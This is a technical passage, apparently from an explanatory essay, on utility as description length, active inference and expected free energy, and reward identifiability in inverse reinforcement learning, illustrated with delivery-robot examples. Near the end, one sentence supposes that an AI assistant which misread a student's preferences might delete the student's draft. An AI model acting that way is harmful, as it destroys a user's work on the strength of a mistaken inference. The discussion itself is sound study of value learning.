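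The robot also needs a source of randomness to mix its routes, such as a wheel with 100 numbers that spins before every trip. To match the model, the robot takes the first route on 9 of the numbers, the second on 24 and the third on 67. Since the number determines the route, the entropy of wheel and route together is always $\log 100 = 4.61$, whatever rule the robot uses. When the model is extended to include the wheel, it treats the numbers as equally likely and independent of the route. A robot that always takes the third route still has a divergence of 0.41, but the mixing robot's divergence rises from 0 to 0.83 because its route depends on the wheel.

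The device restores the original ranking. But the robot now closest to the model takes the third route every time, while the model gives that route a probability of only 67%. And if the description leaves out the wheel, the mixing robot is closest again. In the comments, Edouard Harris worked out a more general construction, which adds a variable independent of the outcome. The randomness of that variable has to fall by exactly as much as the outcome's rises, and there is no reason to expect a real system to contain such a variable.

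Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the rewriting could work for a goal such as maximising paperclips, since this utility has no maximum but no code can have negative length. Rohin Shah answered that a world with room for more paperclips is bigger, and takes more bits to describe before anyone optimises it. Wentworth's technical answer is to cap the number of paperclips at $n$ and let $n$ grow. With one unit of utility per paperclip and $\alpha = 1$, the code length for $x$ paperclips is $\log Z_n - x$. The term $\log Z_n$ grows without limit as $n$ grows, but it is the same for every $x$, so each extra paperclip still shortens the code by one unit and the ranking is preserved. In the limit, however, the weights no longer have a finite sum, so they don't define a distribution for the world to match.

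Another commenter, localdeity, objected that code length does not measure effort. Putting ten heavy rocks in the top row of a wall of cubbyholes narrows down the possibilities as much as putting them in the bottom row, but it takes far more work. Wentworth replied that energy has other uses, so a fair description has to include the rest of the world. The objection does not affect the equivalence, which compares policies under a single goal, but it is a reason not to use code length to compare how much agents with different goals have achieved.

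Alex Mennen distinguished Wentworth's conversion from the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which combines utilities with the probabilities that represent an agent's beliefs. Wentworth's conversion turns utility into a distribution without using those beliefs.

### Free energy in perception and action

Wentworth guessed that Friston had already said all this. The commenter mattmacdermott confirmed that the average code length is one of two terms in the quantity that active inference agents minimise when they choose actions. The other term concerns information and comes from active inference's account of perception.

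A perceiving agent has a model of how hidden states $s$ produce observations $o$. It starts with a prior $p(s)$ and knows how likely each observation is in each state, $p(o \mid s)$. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after an observation, but is often too expensive to compute. The agent can instead look for a belief $q(s)$ that minimises the variational free energy,

$$F[q] = \sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = \mathrm{KL}(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)) - \log p(o).$$

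Suppose a customer is equally likely to be at the left or right door, and a light on the left is on 80% of the time if the customer is there and 20% of the time otherwise. The robot sees the light on. If it keeps its even belief, its free energy is 0.92. If it moves to 80% for the left door, which is the answer by Bayes' rule, its free energy falls to 0.69. It can go no lower, because 0.69 is $-\log p(o)$, the "surprise" of seeing the light. (The word refers only to improbability, not to a feeling.)

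Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, points out that minimising free energy without restrictions is exactly Bayesian inference. Predictions about neural circuits come from further assumptions, for example that beliefs take the form of bell curves.

Changing a belief cannot reduce the surprise of an observation that has already happened, but acting can change what the agent observes next. Since the agent has not yet seen those observations, it averages over them. It also needs a distribution that says which observations it prefers, written $p_*(o)$. The result is the expected free energy $G$, which Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, writes for an action $a$ as

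$$-G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}[\log p_*(o)] + I(s;o\mid a).$$

The first term is minus Wentworth's average code length. The second is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about hidden states. It equals the entropy of the observations minus the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Substituting this gives an equivalent form,

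$$G(a) = \mathrm{KL}(q(o\mid a)\,\|\,p_*(o)) + \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid a)}[H(p(o\mid s))].$$

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) calls these terms risk and ambiguity. Risk is the mismatch between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the noise in observations when the state is known.

### When information changes the choice

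Suppose the robot must take one of two lanes to reach the two doors. One lane is smooth, and the other passes a sign that points to the customer's door. The robot's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.4 to a smooth road and 0.3 to each reading of the sign. The last row of the table shows what happens if the sign is broken and points at random.

| Lane | Expected log-preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | $G$ |
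|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Working sign | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Broken sign | −1.20 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

The robot should take the smooth lane if only its preferences count. Expected free energy favours the lane with the working sign, because the information is worth 0.69 and the robot gives up only 0.29 for it. If the sign is broken, the smooth lane is better on both measures.

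The robot's choice can be interpreted as curiosity or as a preference for variety. In terms of risk, the smooth lane is worse because it always produces the same observation, while the robot prefers a mixture of observations. The robot's behaviour here is the same under both interpretations because the formulas are equal.

An objective's decomposition can contain an information term even when the objective as a whole does not reward information. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses a variant that maximises information gain and minimises the divergence between expected and preferred observations, averaged over hidden states. With the working sign, the divergence is 1.20 and the information gain is 0.69, so the total is 0.51. With the broken sign, the divergence is 0.51 and the information gain is 0, so the total is the same. The robot is indifferent between a sign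 that helps and one that points at random, because the information term cancels part of the divergence and leaves only the risk.

An ordinary reward maximiser also seeks information, but only when the information can help it get more reward. If delivering to the correct door is worth $v$, reading the sign is worth $v/2$, because it raises the chance of success from one half to certainty. The reward maximiser will therefore give up 0.29 to read the sign only if $v$ is above 0.58. A robot that minimises expected free energy will read the sign even if it has no parcel to deliver, as long as its model includes the customer's location.

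The scale of the preferences also matters, unlike in ordinary utility theory, where multiplying a utility function by 3 never changes what an expected utility maximiser does. If we triple the robot's log-preferences and rescale the probabilities, the smooth lane has a $G$ of 0.61 and the lane with the working sign has a $G$ of 0.78, so the robot no longer reads the sign. Tripling the log-preferences gives them more weight relative to information gain, which has a fixed unit.

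In Kouw's experiments with a simple maze, a reward was in the left or right arm and a cue revealed which. Across 200 trials, a planner that minimised expected free energy read the cue and reached the reward every time. A planner that placed no value on information reached it 82% of the time.

On a larger grid, where the cue was several steps out of the way, the planner using expected free energy never read it and reached the rewarding goal in only 45% of trials. When Kouw rewrote the planner's preferences so that losses counted more heavily, it read the cue every time and failed only once in 200 trials. The formula for $G$ was the same in both runs, so whether the agent explored depended on how the task's rewards were converted into probabilities.

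### When active inference maximises reward

If the agent can observe states directly, there is no ambiguity, so expected free energy equals the divergence between predicted and preferred states. In coding terms, this is the average code length minus the entropy of the states that the plan leads to.

Suppose an office wants 60% of its parcels at the front desk and 40% in its lockers. The robot can drive to the front desk every time, or put each parcel on a shuttle that stops at the front desk 60% of the time and at the lockers otherwise. If utilities are log-probabilities under the preferred distribution, always driving to the front desk is better, with a utility of −0.51 compared with an average of −0.67 for the shuttle. But the divergence from the preferred distribution is 0.51 for always driving to the front desk and 0 for the shuttle, so an active inference robot uses the shuttle.

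Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, ask whether an agent should match its preferred distribution or just seek outcomes that have high probability under it. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, makes a similar distinction between "divergence" and "evidence" objectives and uses it to explain where many exploration methods come from.

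The disagreement disappears when preferences are sharp enough. The robot switches to the front desk once the office wants more than about 84% of its parcels there. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove the general result in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They take a preferred distribution proportional to the exponential of reward. As this distribution concentrates on the best states, a plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. Among plans that do this equally well, minimising expected free energy selects the one that leaves future states most uncertain, which Da Costa and colleagues interpret as keeping options open.

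Even then, the standard scheme guarantees optimal actions only when planning one step ahead, because it evaluates fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a robot can take a certain reward of 0.6, or drive to a junction where a light will show which of two exits gives a reward of 1. A robot following a fixed plan would pick the right exit half the time, so the standard scheme values the junction at 0.5 and the robot takes the 0.6. A robot that plans to respond to the light values the junction at 1. Da Costa and colleagues show that a recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, which considers what the agent will do in each state it might reach, is optimal for any finite number of steps.

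van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2020), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, reach reward maximisation from the opposite direction. They multiply a model of the system by $\exp(-\lambda \times \text{cost})$ and fit beliefs about future states and actions to the result. In general this does not give the optimal control. They find two sufficient conditions under which it does. One is that the system is deterministic and the controller uses a single estimate of its current state. The other, subject to some technical requirements, is that $\lambda$ approaches zero, which makes the preferences almost flat.

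The two limits differ because the two objectives differ. Da Costa and colleagues keep the predictions accurate, so the only obstacle is the entropy term, and sharp preferences outweigh it. In van de Laar and colleagues' scheme, the agent's beliefs about the future can shift towards good outcomes, as they do when an agent conditions on success. With that optimism, an even gamble on 0 or 2 is worth 1.43 when $\lambda = 1$, more than a sure 1.2, but only 1.05 when $\lambda = 0.1$. The agent then prefers the sure option only slightly, 50.4% to 49.6%, but a controller that always takes the most probable action will still choose it. The optimism disappears in a deterministic system, where each action has only one possible outcome.

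In their simulation of a linear system with random noise, the active inference controller with $\lambda = 1$ steered more gently than the optimal controller and had a higher total cost. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two were almost indistinguishable.

Gershman considers three further special cases. If the agent's preferred distribution is the exponential of its utilities, planning by free energy may be just "Bayesian decision theory in disguise". If the agent uses its own predictions in place of separate preferences, it avoids variable outcomes, the reverse of what the robot did with the shuttle. If the policy completely determines the observations, expected free energy reduces to information gain. This last case is of limited use, because the agent learns nothing from an observation it can predict with certainty.

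### Where the goal enters the model

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference between active inference and planning as inference to where the goal enters. Planning as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and conditions on an extra variable meaning "this went well". Active inference builds the goal into the model, as a prior that favours rewarding observations. In the paper's derivation, only encoding the goal as a prior produces an information-gain term. Planning as inference explores only by varying its actions at random.

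Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, consider the distinction less important. They see the extra variable as a general way of writing a cost as a log-probability, and derive active inference as planning as inference in a partly observed world, with the cost defined on observations. But they analyse a different formula, in which the desired observations are inserted as if they had already happened. This removes the average over what the agent might observe, which is needed to measure how much the agent expects to learn. Gottwald and Braun likewise find that one version of active inference is a special case of planning as inference, while the more popular version, which uses expected free energy, is not.

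In the popular version of the free energy framework, perception and action minimise different quantities, though part of the framework's appeal was that they would minimise the same one. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes an agent that minimises variational free energy to perceive and, in a separate calculation, minimises expected free energy to choose its actions. Gottwald and Braun explain that the two are hard to merge because expected free energy depends on the agent's beliefs. If the model includes expected free energy, the model changes while the agent is fitting its beliefs to it. Researchers usually ignore this dependence, and Gottwald and Braun call ignoring it a design choice that does not follow from the mathematics.

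Recent work tries to restore the single objective. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) multiplies the agent's model by a preference prior and by "epistemic priors", which favour informative plans. Minimising ordinary variational free energy then trades off expected free energy against a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends this to agents that are still learning how their world works. It also adds a correction that cancels variational free energy's reward for random actions, the same kind of reward that favoured mixing in the delivery robot example.

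These constructions produce one formula, but the epistemic priors depend on the beliefs the agent is fitting, so the difficulty Gottwald and Braun identified is now in the priors. Kouw instead requires, outside the model, that the agent expect to learn at least a set amount. This requirement determines a weight $\gamma$ on information gain. Setting $\gamma = 1$ recovers expected free energy exactly, while $\gamma = 0$ leaves expected log-preference with a KL penalty on the policy, which is the KL-regularised objective again.

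### The dark room and the place of desire

In a review of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang raises the objection that if brains only try to predict what they will observe, people should be content to sit in a dark room where nothing happens. How strong the objection is depends on where the preferred distribution comes from.

Suppose the agent's preferred distribution is its own forecast, as in the formula Gershman starts from. The expected free energy is then the ambiguity, which is the entropy of the observations minus the information gain. A dark room scores 0, the lowest possible value. The lane with the working sign also scores 0, because its entropy and information gain are both 0.69. Curiosity can make informative places score as well as the dark room but never better, so it does not answer the objection.

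The usual reply, which Lang mentions without being convinced, is that people start out predicting a desirable world and act to make the prediction true. Suppose a robot's prior assigns 99% probability to an hour of deliveries and 1% to an hour in a dark garage. The deliveries have a surprise of 0.01 and the dark garage has a surprise of 4.61, so the robot goes out.

This works only if the prior is not updated from experience. Suppose the robot treats its prior as a record of 99 hours of deliveries and 1 hour of darkness, and adds each new hour to the record. After 300 hours in the dark garage, its probability of darkness is 301 in 400, or about 75%, and deliveries are now the surprising outcome. To keep preferring deliveries, the robot needs a distribution that guides its actions but, unlike its forecasts, is not updated on evidence.

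Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires in this way, by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas an agent with a desire tries to change the world to match the desire. By this standard, the robot's preferred distribution is a desire, even though it consists of probabilities.

Writers on active inference disagree about whether to describe preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) does so, whereas Kouw holds that desired outcomes should not be viewed as prior knowledge.

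Calling preferences beliefs is most plausible for bodily states such as temperature. A healthy animal is usually close to its ideal temperature, so what it expects is close to what it needs. Gershman describes a broader assumption that creatures inherit a belief that bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much time in those states left fewer descendants.

In Gershman's example, someone born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods, but this does not make the lack desirable. To plan well, that person needs both an accurate forecast of going without and a wish to avoid it, and a single probability cannot represent both. The formula for expected free energy contains the forecast $q(o \mid a)$ and the preference $p_*(o)$ as separate distributions, so the agent still has desires, but they are expressed as probabilities.

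A theory that used one distribution for both preferences and predictions would be more radical. Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as relying on a biased model that predicts the agent's preferences will be fulfilled. If that bias affected the agent's forecasts, changing its goals would change what it expected to happen. A robot that wanted a clear bridge would expect one, and might set off with too little charge for the detour. An experimenter could test for this by changing an agent's goals, keeping its evidence the same, and checking whether its forecasts change.

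### Whether the framework rules anything out

Active inference can fit any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the preferred distribution. For example, a robot that circles its depot all day can be described as preferring the observations that circling produces. This is equivalent to giving an agent a utility function that rewards whatever it does, but written as a probability. Gottwald and Braun note that the difference between active inference and utility-based frameworks starts to vanish once utilities become something like log-probabilities, because utility can then explain arbitrary behaviour too.

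Gershman distinguishes the free energy principle, which is mathematics that no experiment could refute, from theories that apply it to brains. Those theories can be wrong, but Gershman finds no fixed set of claims that distinguishes them from their rivals, because different applications assume different models and approximations. When a prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. Evidence that people seek information doesn't favor these theories over ordinary decision theory, which also predicts this behavior whenever the information might be useful later.

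Information that an agent can never use provides a sharper test. In some versions of the theory, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$. Suppose two lanes are otherwise equally attractive, but one has a sign that answers a question irrelevant to anything the robot will do. If the question has two equally likely answers, reading the sign lowers $G$ by about 0.69, so the robot should take that lane twice as often, because $\exp(0.69) \approx 2$. A reward maximiser would have no reason to favour it. The theory no longer predicts a specific ratio if the modeller adds a free parameter for how random the choices are. A decision theorist could also match the prediction by counting information gain as a utility, which Gershman points out is a legitimate special case.

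## Which rewards fit the same behaviour

The rewritings so far convert one known objective into another. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to work out, from behaviour alone, which rewards could have produced it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the optimal control, and to economists who wanted to infer utility functions from choices.

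Suppose the observer has every advantage: unlimited observations, exact knowledge of the environment and the discount, and the rule by which the agent turns rewards into actions. (An observer who must also infer that rule faces further ambiguity.) Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that many rewards still fit. If the reward $R$ depends only on the state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

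$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ and $P_\pi$ is the same table for the policy. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state to an agent that follows $\pi$. The condition therefore holds when no action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state than the policy's own action.

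A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, because every policy is then optimal. If two rewards satisfy it, so does their sum. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward that is zero in most states and under which the observed actions do much better than the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the rejected candidates fit the behaviour just as well.

### Potential shaping

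Andrew Ng and colleagues described an important family of interchangeable rewards in 1999. Assign any number $\varphi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s).$$

The agent in effect receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays back the full potential when it leaves.

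Suppose a robot stands at the start of a corridor with three states: start, middle and goal. It can move either way or wait. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, where the task ends, and its discount factor is 0.9. Let the potential be 5 in the middle and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −4 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −5 |
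| Wait in the middle | 0 | −0.5 |

Walking straight to the goal has a return of $4.5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0.9$, the same as under the original reward, even though the shaped reward seems to favour the middle and punish reaching the goal. Going back to collect the 4.5 again gains nothing, because a round trip from the start has a return of $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. Once in the middle, the robot goes on to the goal because that loses 4, while waiting forever loses a total of 5. If the designers had given 4.5 for entering the middle without the later deduction, shuttling back and forth would have a return of 23.7 and finishing only 5.4.

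The general proof adds up the extra rewards along any run that visits states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1})-\varphi(s_t)\big) = -\varphi(s_0).$$

Each potential after the first appears twice in the return, with opposite signs, and cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy cannot affect. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount.

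In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of zero, because the agent never leaves it and so the potential added on entry is never subtracted. If the goal in the corridor had a potential of −5, walking to it would be worth −3.15 and the robot would do better to stay at the start.

Shaping also leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged, because it lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same $\varphi(s)$, and the action probabilities depend only on differences between these values.

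### Redistribution over next states

Another adjustment preserves behaviour only while the transition probabilities stay the same. When an action can lead to several next states, the agent's choice depends on the average reward over them. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves this average S′-redistribution. For the bridge that is clear half the time, one reward gives 4 or 0 and the other always gives 2, so both average 2. S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to a step that never happens, because that step doesn't affect the average.

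Skalse and colleagues prove that after even a small change in the transition probabilities, the observed behaviour can leave the average reward completely unconstrained. Suppose the true reward for crossing the bridge is 2 whether or not there is a jam, and the bridge is clear 50% of the time. A reward of −598 for a clear bridge and 602 for a jam also averages 2, so it fits the observed behaviour equally well. If the chance of a clear bridge rises to 51%, the true reward still averages 2, but the other reward averages −10. Other pairs of rewards that average 2 at 50% could give any average at 51%.

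The example needs enormous rewards because the change is tiny. If the observer knows that no reward exceeds 10 in size, the same change can move the average by at most 0.16. The result also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. An observer could rule out redistribution by assuming the reward depends only on the present state and action, but that assumption doesn't fit a robot that dislikes jams, because its reward depends on whether it meets one.

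Skalse and Abate prove that, in a fixed environment, the only changes to a reward that keep all policies in the same order are shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Multiplication never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. Shaping leaves them unchanged as long as the discount is the same, and redistribution does so only for the original transition probabilities.

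### Matching the data to the use

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what someone wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat both the data and the use as functions of the reward. Let $f(R)$ be the data that reward $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ the result that someone wants to compute from it. With unlimited data, a learner can end up with any reward $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R)$. The data are sufficient when

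$$f(R') = f(R) \quad\text{implies}\quad g(R') = g(R).$$

Some rewards can't be told apart by any observation of the kind being collected. The data are still sufficient for a particular use if, whenever they can't distinguish two rewards, mistaking one for the other is harmless for that use.

If the delivery robot always takes its third route, route scores of 0, 1, 2 and of 1, 0, 2 both fit its behaviour. Either set is enough to make a second robot behave the same way, but not to decide what it should do when the third route closes, because the two sets rank the other two routes differently.

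The table gives the ambiguity of several kinds of data in a known environment. Noisy comparisons come from a judge who sees two runs and tries to pick the better one. The probability that the judge succeeds rises with the difference in return, following the same exponential rule as a soft-optimal choice.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
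| A soft-optimal policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |

Knowing an agent's optimal behaviour is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, but usually not enough to rank the other policies. Soft-optimal behaviour is enough for both, because how often the agent takes a worse action shows how much worse it is. An observer who sees only an optimal agent's trajectories, rather than its whole policy, knows even less, because the rewards in states the agent never visits can be almost anything, as long as they do not make visiting those states worthwhile.

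Comparisons can distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour. If a judge compares a run over a clear bridge with a run over a jammed one, the judge's choices reveal whether the rewards are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. Comparing parts of runs can also reveal shaping. In the corridor, under the original reward, walking from the start to the middle is worth the same as waiting at the start, so a judge would choose each half the time. Under the shaped reward, the walk is worth 4.5 more, and the judge would choose it 99% of the time.

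This assumes the judge scores only the part shown. If the judge also gives credit for being closer to the goal, the original reward looks like a shaped one.

Noise makes comparisons more informative if the observer knows its exact form. A judge who never errs always prefers the second route to the first, whether the second is worth 1 or 1.9. A noisy judge prefers it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 87% of the time if it is worth 1.9. When outcomes are uncertain, the optimal policy can depend on the size of the gap, so error-free comparisons of single runs may not determine that policy. Error-free comparisons between gambles over runs do reveal the relative sizes of the gaps.

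Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity about the reward when each rules out rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so adding more kinds may help less than observing the same agent in another environment.

### What other environments reveal

Behaviour in one environment reflects both the reward for an action and the value of where it leads, without separating the two. Suppose a soft-optimal robot with $\beta = 1$ chooses between two roads. The left road gives $d$ more reward now and $x$ more one step later, with no further choices to make. The logarithm of the robot's odds of going left is $d + \gamma x$, where $\gamma$ is its discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot goes left 87% of the time, this logarithm is 1.9, which fits a robot with $d = 1$ and $x = 1$ but also one with $d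 = 1.9$ and $x = 0$. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 instead, the first robot would go left 82% of the time and the second still 87%.

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

produces the policy $\pi$, and $v(s)$ is then the value of state $s$. The first term is the reward that makes any random policy soft-optimal, and the rest is potential shaping with $\varphi = -v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward contains $nk$ numbers, but the policy reveals only $n(k-1)$ because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The $n$ values of $v$ are left free. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly make $v$ constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent cares only about immediate rewards.

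If an observer sees agents with the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors, the reward must fit both policies. Cao and colleagues prove that this usually determines the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the exception, which occurs when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

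It fails, for example, if the robot's actions never affect the weather and the observer varies only the discount. The robot's reward may be higher in sunshine, but the robot cannot get more sunshine, so its choices will not reveal this at any discount. If it could drive to a sunnier district, its choices would give the observer some evidence of how its reward depends on sunshine.

Even when two discounts are enough in principle, they may be too similar to help in practice. At a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.90, the robot with $d = 1$ and $x = 1$ goes left about 0.1 percentage points less often, a difference that would take hundreds of thousands of choices to detect. More generally, Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when the equations for the two environments nearly coincide.

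Observing behaviour before a deadline can replace observing it in another environment. On the last step, the future no longer matters, so a robot's choice between the two roads reveals $d$ alone. One step earlier, it reveals $d + \gamma x$. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour before a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change with time, the observer knows the reward for finishing, and the states the agent can reach meet certain conditions. A robot that must alternate between two groups of states fails the conditions on reachable states. Adding $c$ to all rewards in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from all rewards in the other never changes its behaviour.

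Each choice by an optimal agent reveals less, since it shows which action is better but not by how much. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always walks to square x by the shortest path. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which is on the way. The observer can move the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4. If the agent then goes to y and stays there, and its discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth more than $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

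An observer who can design any environment can find the whole reward by a method much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out shaping apart from an added constant. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, which halves the candidates for the best state each time. A similar search finds the worst. The observer then tests all the other states at once, offering the agent a choice in each between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, each of the three searches takes seven rounds, so 21 environments are enough.

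This determines the reward except for its unit and zero point. However, an agent with no preferences may behave as if it had some, and no number of experiments can rule that out.

Real experimenters have fewer options. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the observer could only add or remove walls. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The best of many estimates from a single maze still had an error of more than 5 for at least one square. They prove that when the choice of environments is restricted, always picking the one guaranteed to add the most information is close to the best possible strategy.

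### When the assumed model of behaviour is slightly wrong

All of these results depend on the observer knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions. An observer who assumes the wrong rule may infer a reward that produces the observed policy under that rule but is very different from the agent's true reward.

If the observer assumes that the delivery robot always makes the best choice, the robot's actual mixture of routes (0.09, 0.24 and 0.67) implies that all three are equally good, because an optimal agent would never take a worse route. An observer who assumes soft-optimal choice but thinks $\beta$ is 2, when it is really 1, infers scores of 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2. This error is harmless because doubling the scores does not change the ranking of policies.

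Skalse and Abate show that the two standard soft-optimal models can tolerate only this kind of error if the observer needs the ranking of all policies. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more if the observer needs only the optimal policies. The agent then only has to take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. For example, a driver choosing among three routes might take the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, however bad they are. If the true scores are 0, 1 and 2, the observer would infer 0, 0 and 2.08. These scores correctly identify the third route as the best, but they don't show that the second is better than the first.

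*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) investigates exactly which errors each model tolerates. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the STARC distance to tell small errors in the inferred reward from large ones. To compute it, each reward is replaced by the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution. Both replacements are then scaled to length 1, and the distance between them is halved. The STARC distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If it is small, optimising one reward is guaranteed to lose little of the other.

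For a robot that repeatedly chooses among three routes, the smallest equivalent reward is found by subtracting the average score from each route's score. The driver's inferred scores are a distance of 0.26 from the true ones. Swapping the true scores of the two worse routes, to give 1, 0 and 2, puts them 0.5 from the originals.

By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. In the corridor, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 at the goal and discounts by 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. The robot walks to the goal. Under the assumed discount, this behaviour also fits the reward shaped with a potential of 20 in the middle. The shaped reward is 18 for the first step, −19 for reaching the goal and −2 for each wait in the middle. If the observer gives this reward to a robot that discounts by 0.89, it will stop in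 the middle and wait forever, because the discounted total for waiting is −18.2, which is better than −19 for finishing.

The closer the two discounts are, the larger the potential has to be. If the true discount were 0.899, the potential would have to exceed 101. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so a large enough potential always exists. An observer who knows that the robot earns nothing before the goal can exclude all such rewards. Skalse and Abate's definitions allow for this kind of prior knowledge, but an observer of humans seldom knows anything so exact. The behavioural research Skalse and Abate cite also suggests that people do not apply one constant discount rate, which adds a further difficulty.

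Small errors in the observed policy can do similar damage. With $\beta = 1$, a soft-optimal robot that values the left road at 0.01 more than the right takes it 50.25% of the time, and a robot with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. An observer with a record of 1,000 trips could easily confuse the two, even though their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. They note that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have, and that requiring a minimum reward size would exclude such rewards. This makes the result less worrying than the one about discounts.

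Mistakes about the agent's options can be more serious. If the third route was closed but the observer thinks it was open, a robot that took the second route will seem to prefer it to the third. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues which found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. The theorems concern the worst case, so they are compatible with this improvement, but they do mean that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward.

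## Inferring goals when the agent's rationality or beliefs are unknown

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates that an agent's behaviour determines its reward only up to potential shaping, even if the observer knows that the agent is soft-optimal. For people, nobody knows the complete rule that turns rewards into actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student plans perfectly must conclude that the student wanted to be late, while one who assumes that the student overvalues the short term might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI assistant that drew the second conclusion might delete the draft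 so that the student could write it again.

Most people would say the student underestimated the work. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that nobody can reach this judgement from the student's behaviour alone.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's reasoning, biases and limits. A pair fits a policy $\pi$ if

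$$p(R) = \pi.$$

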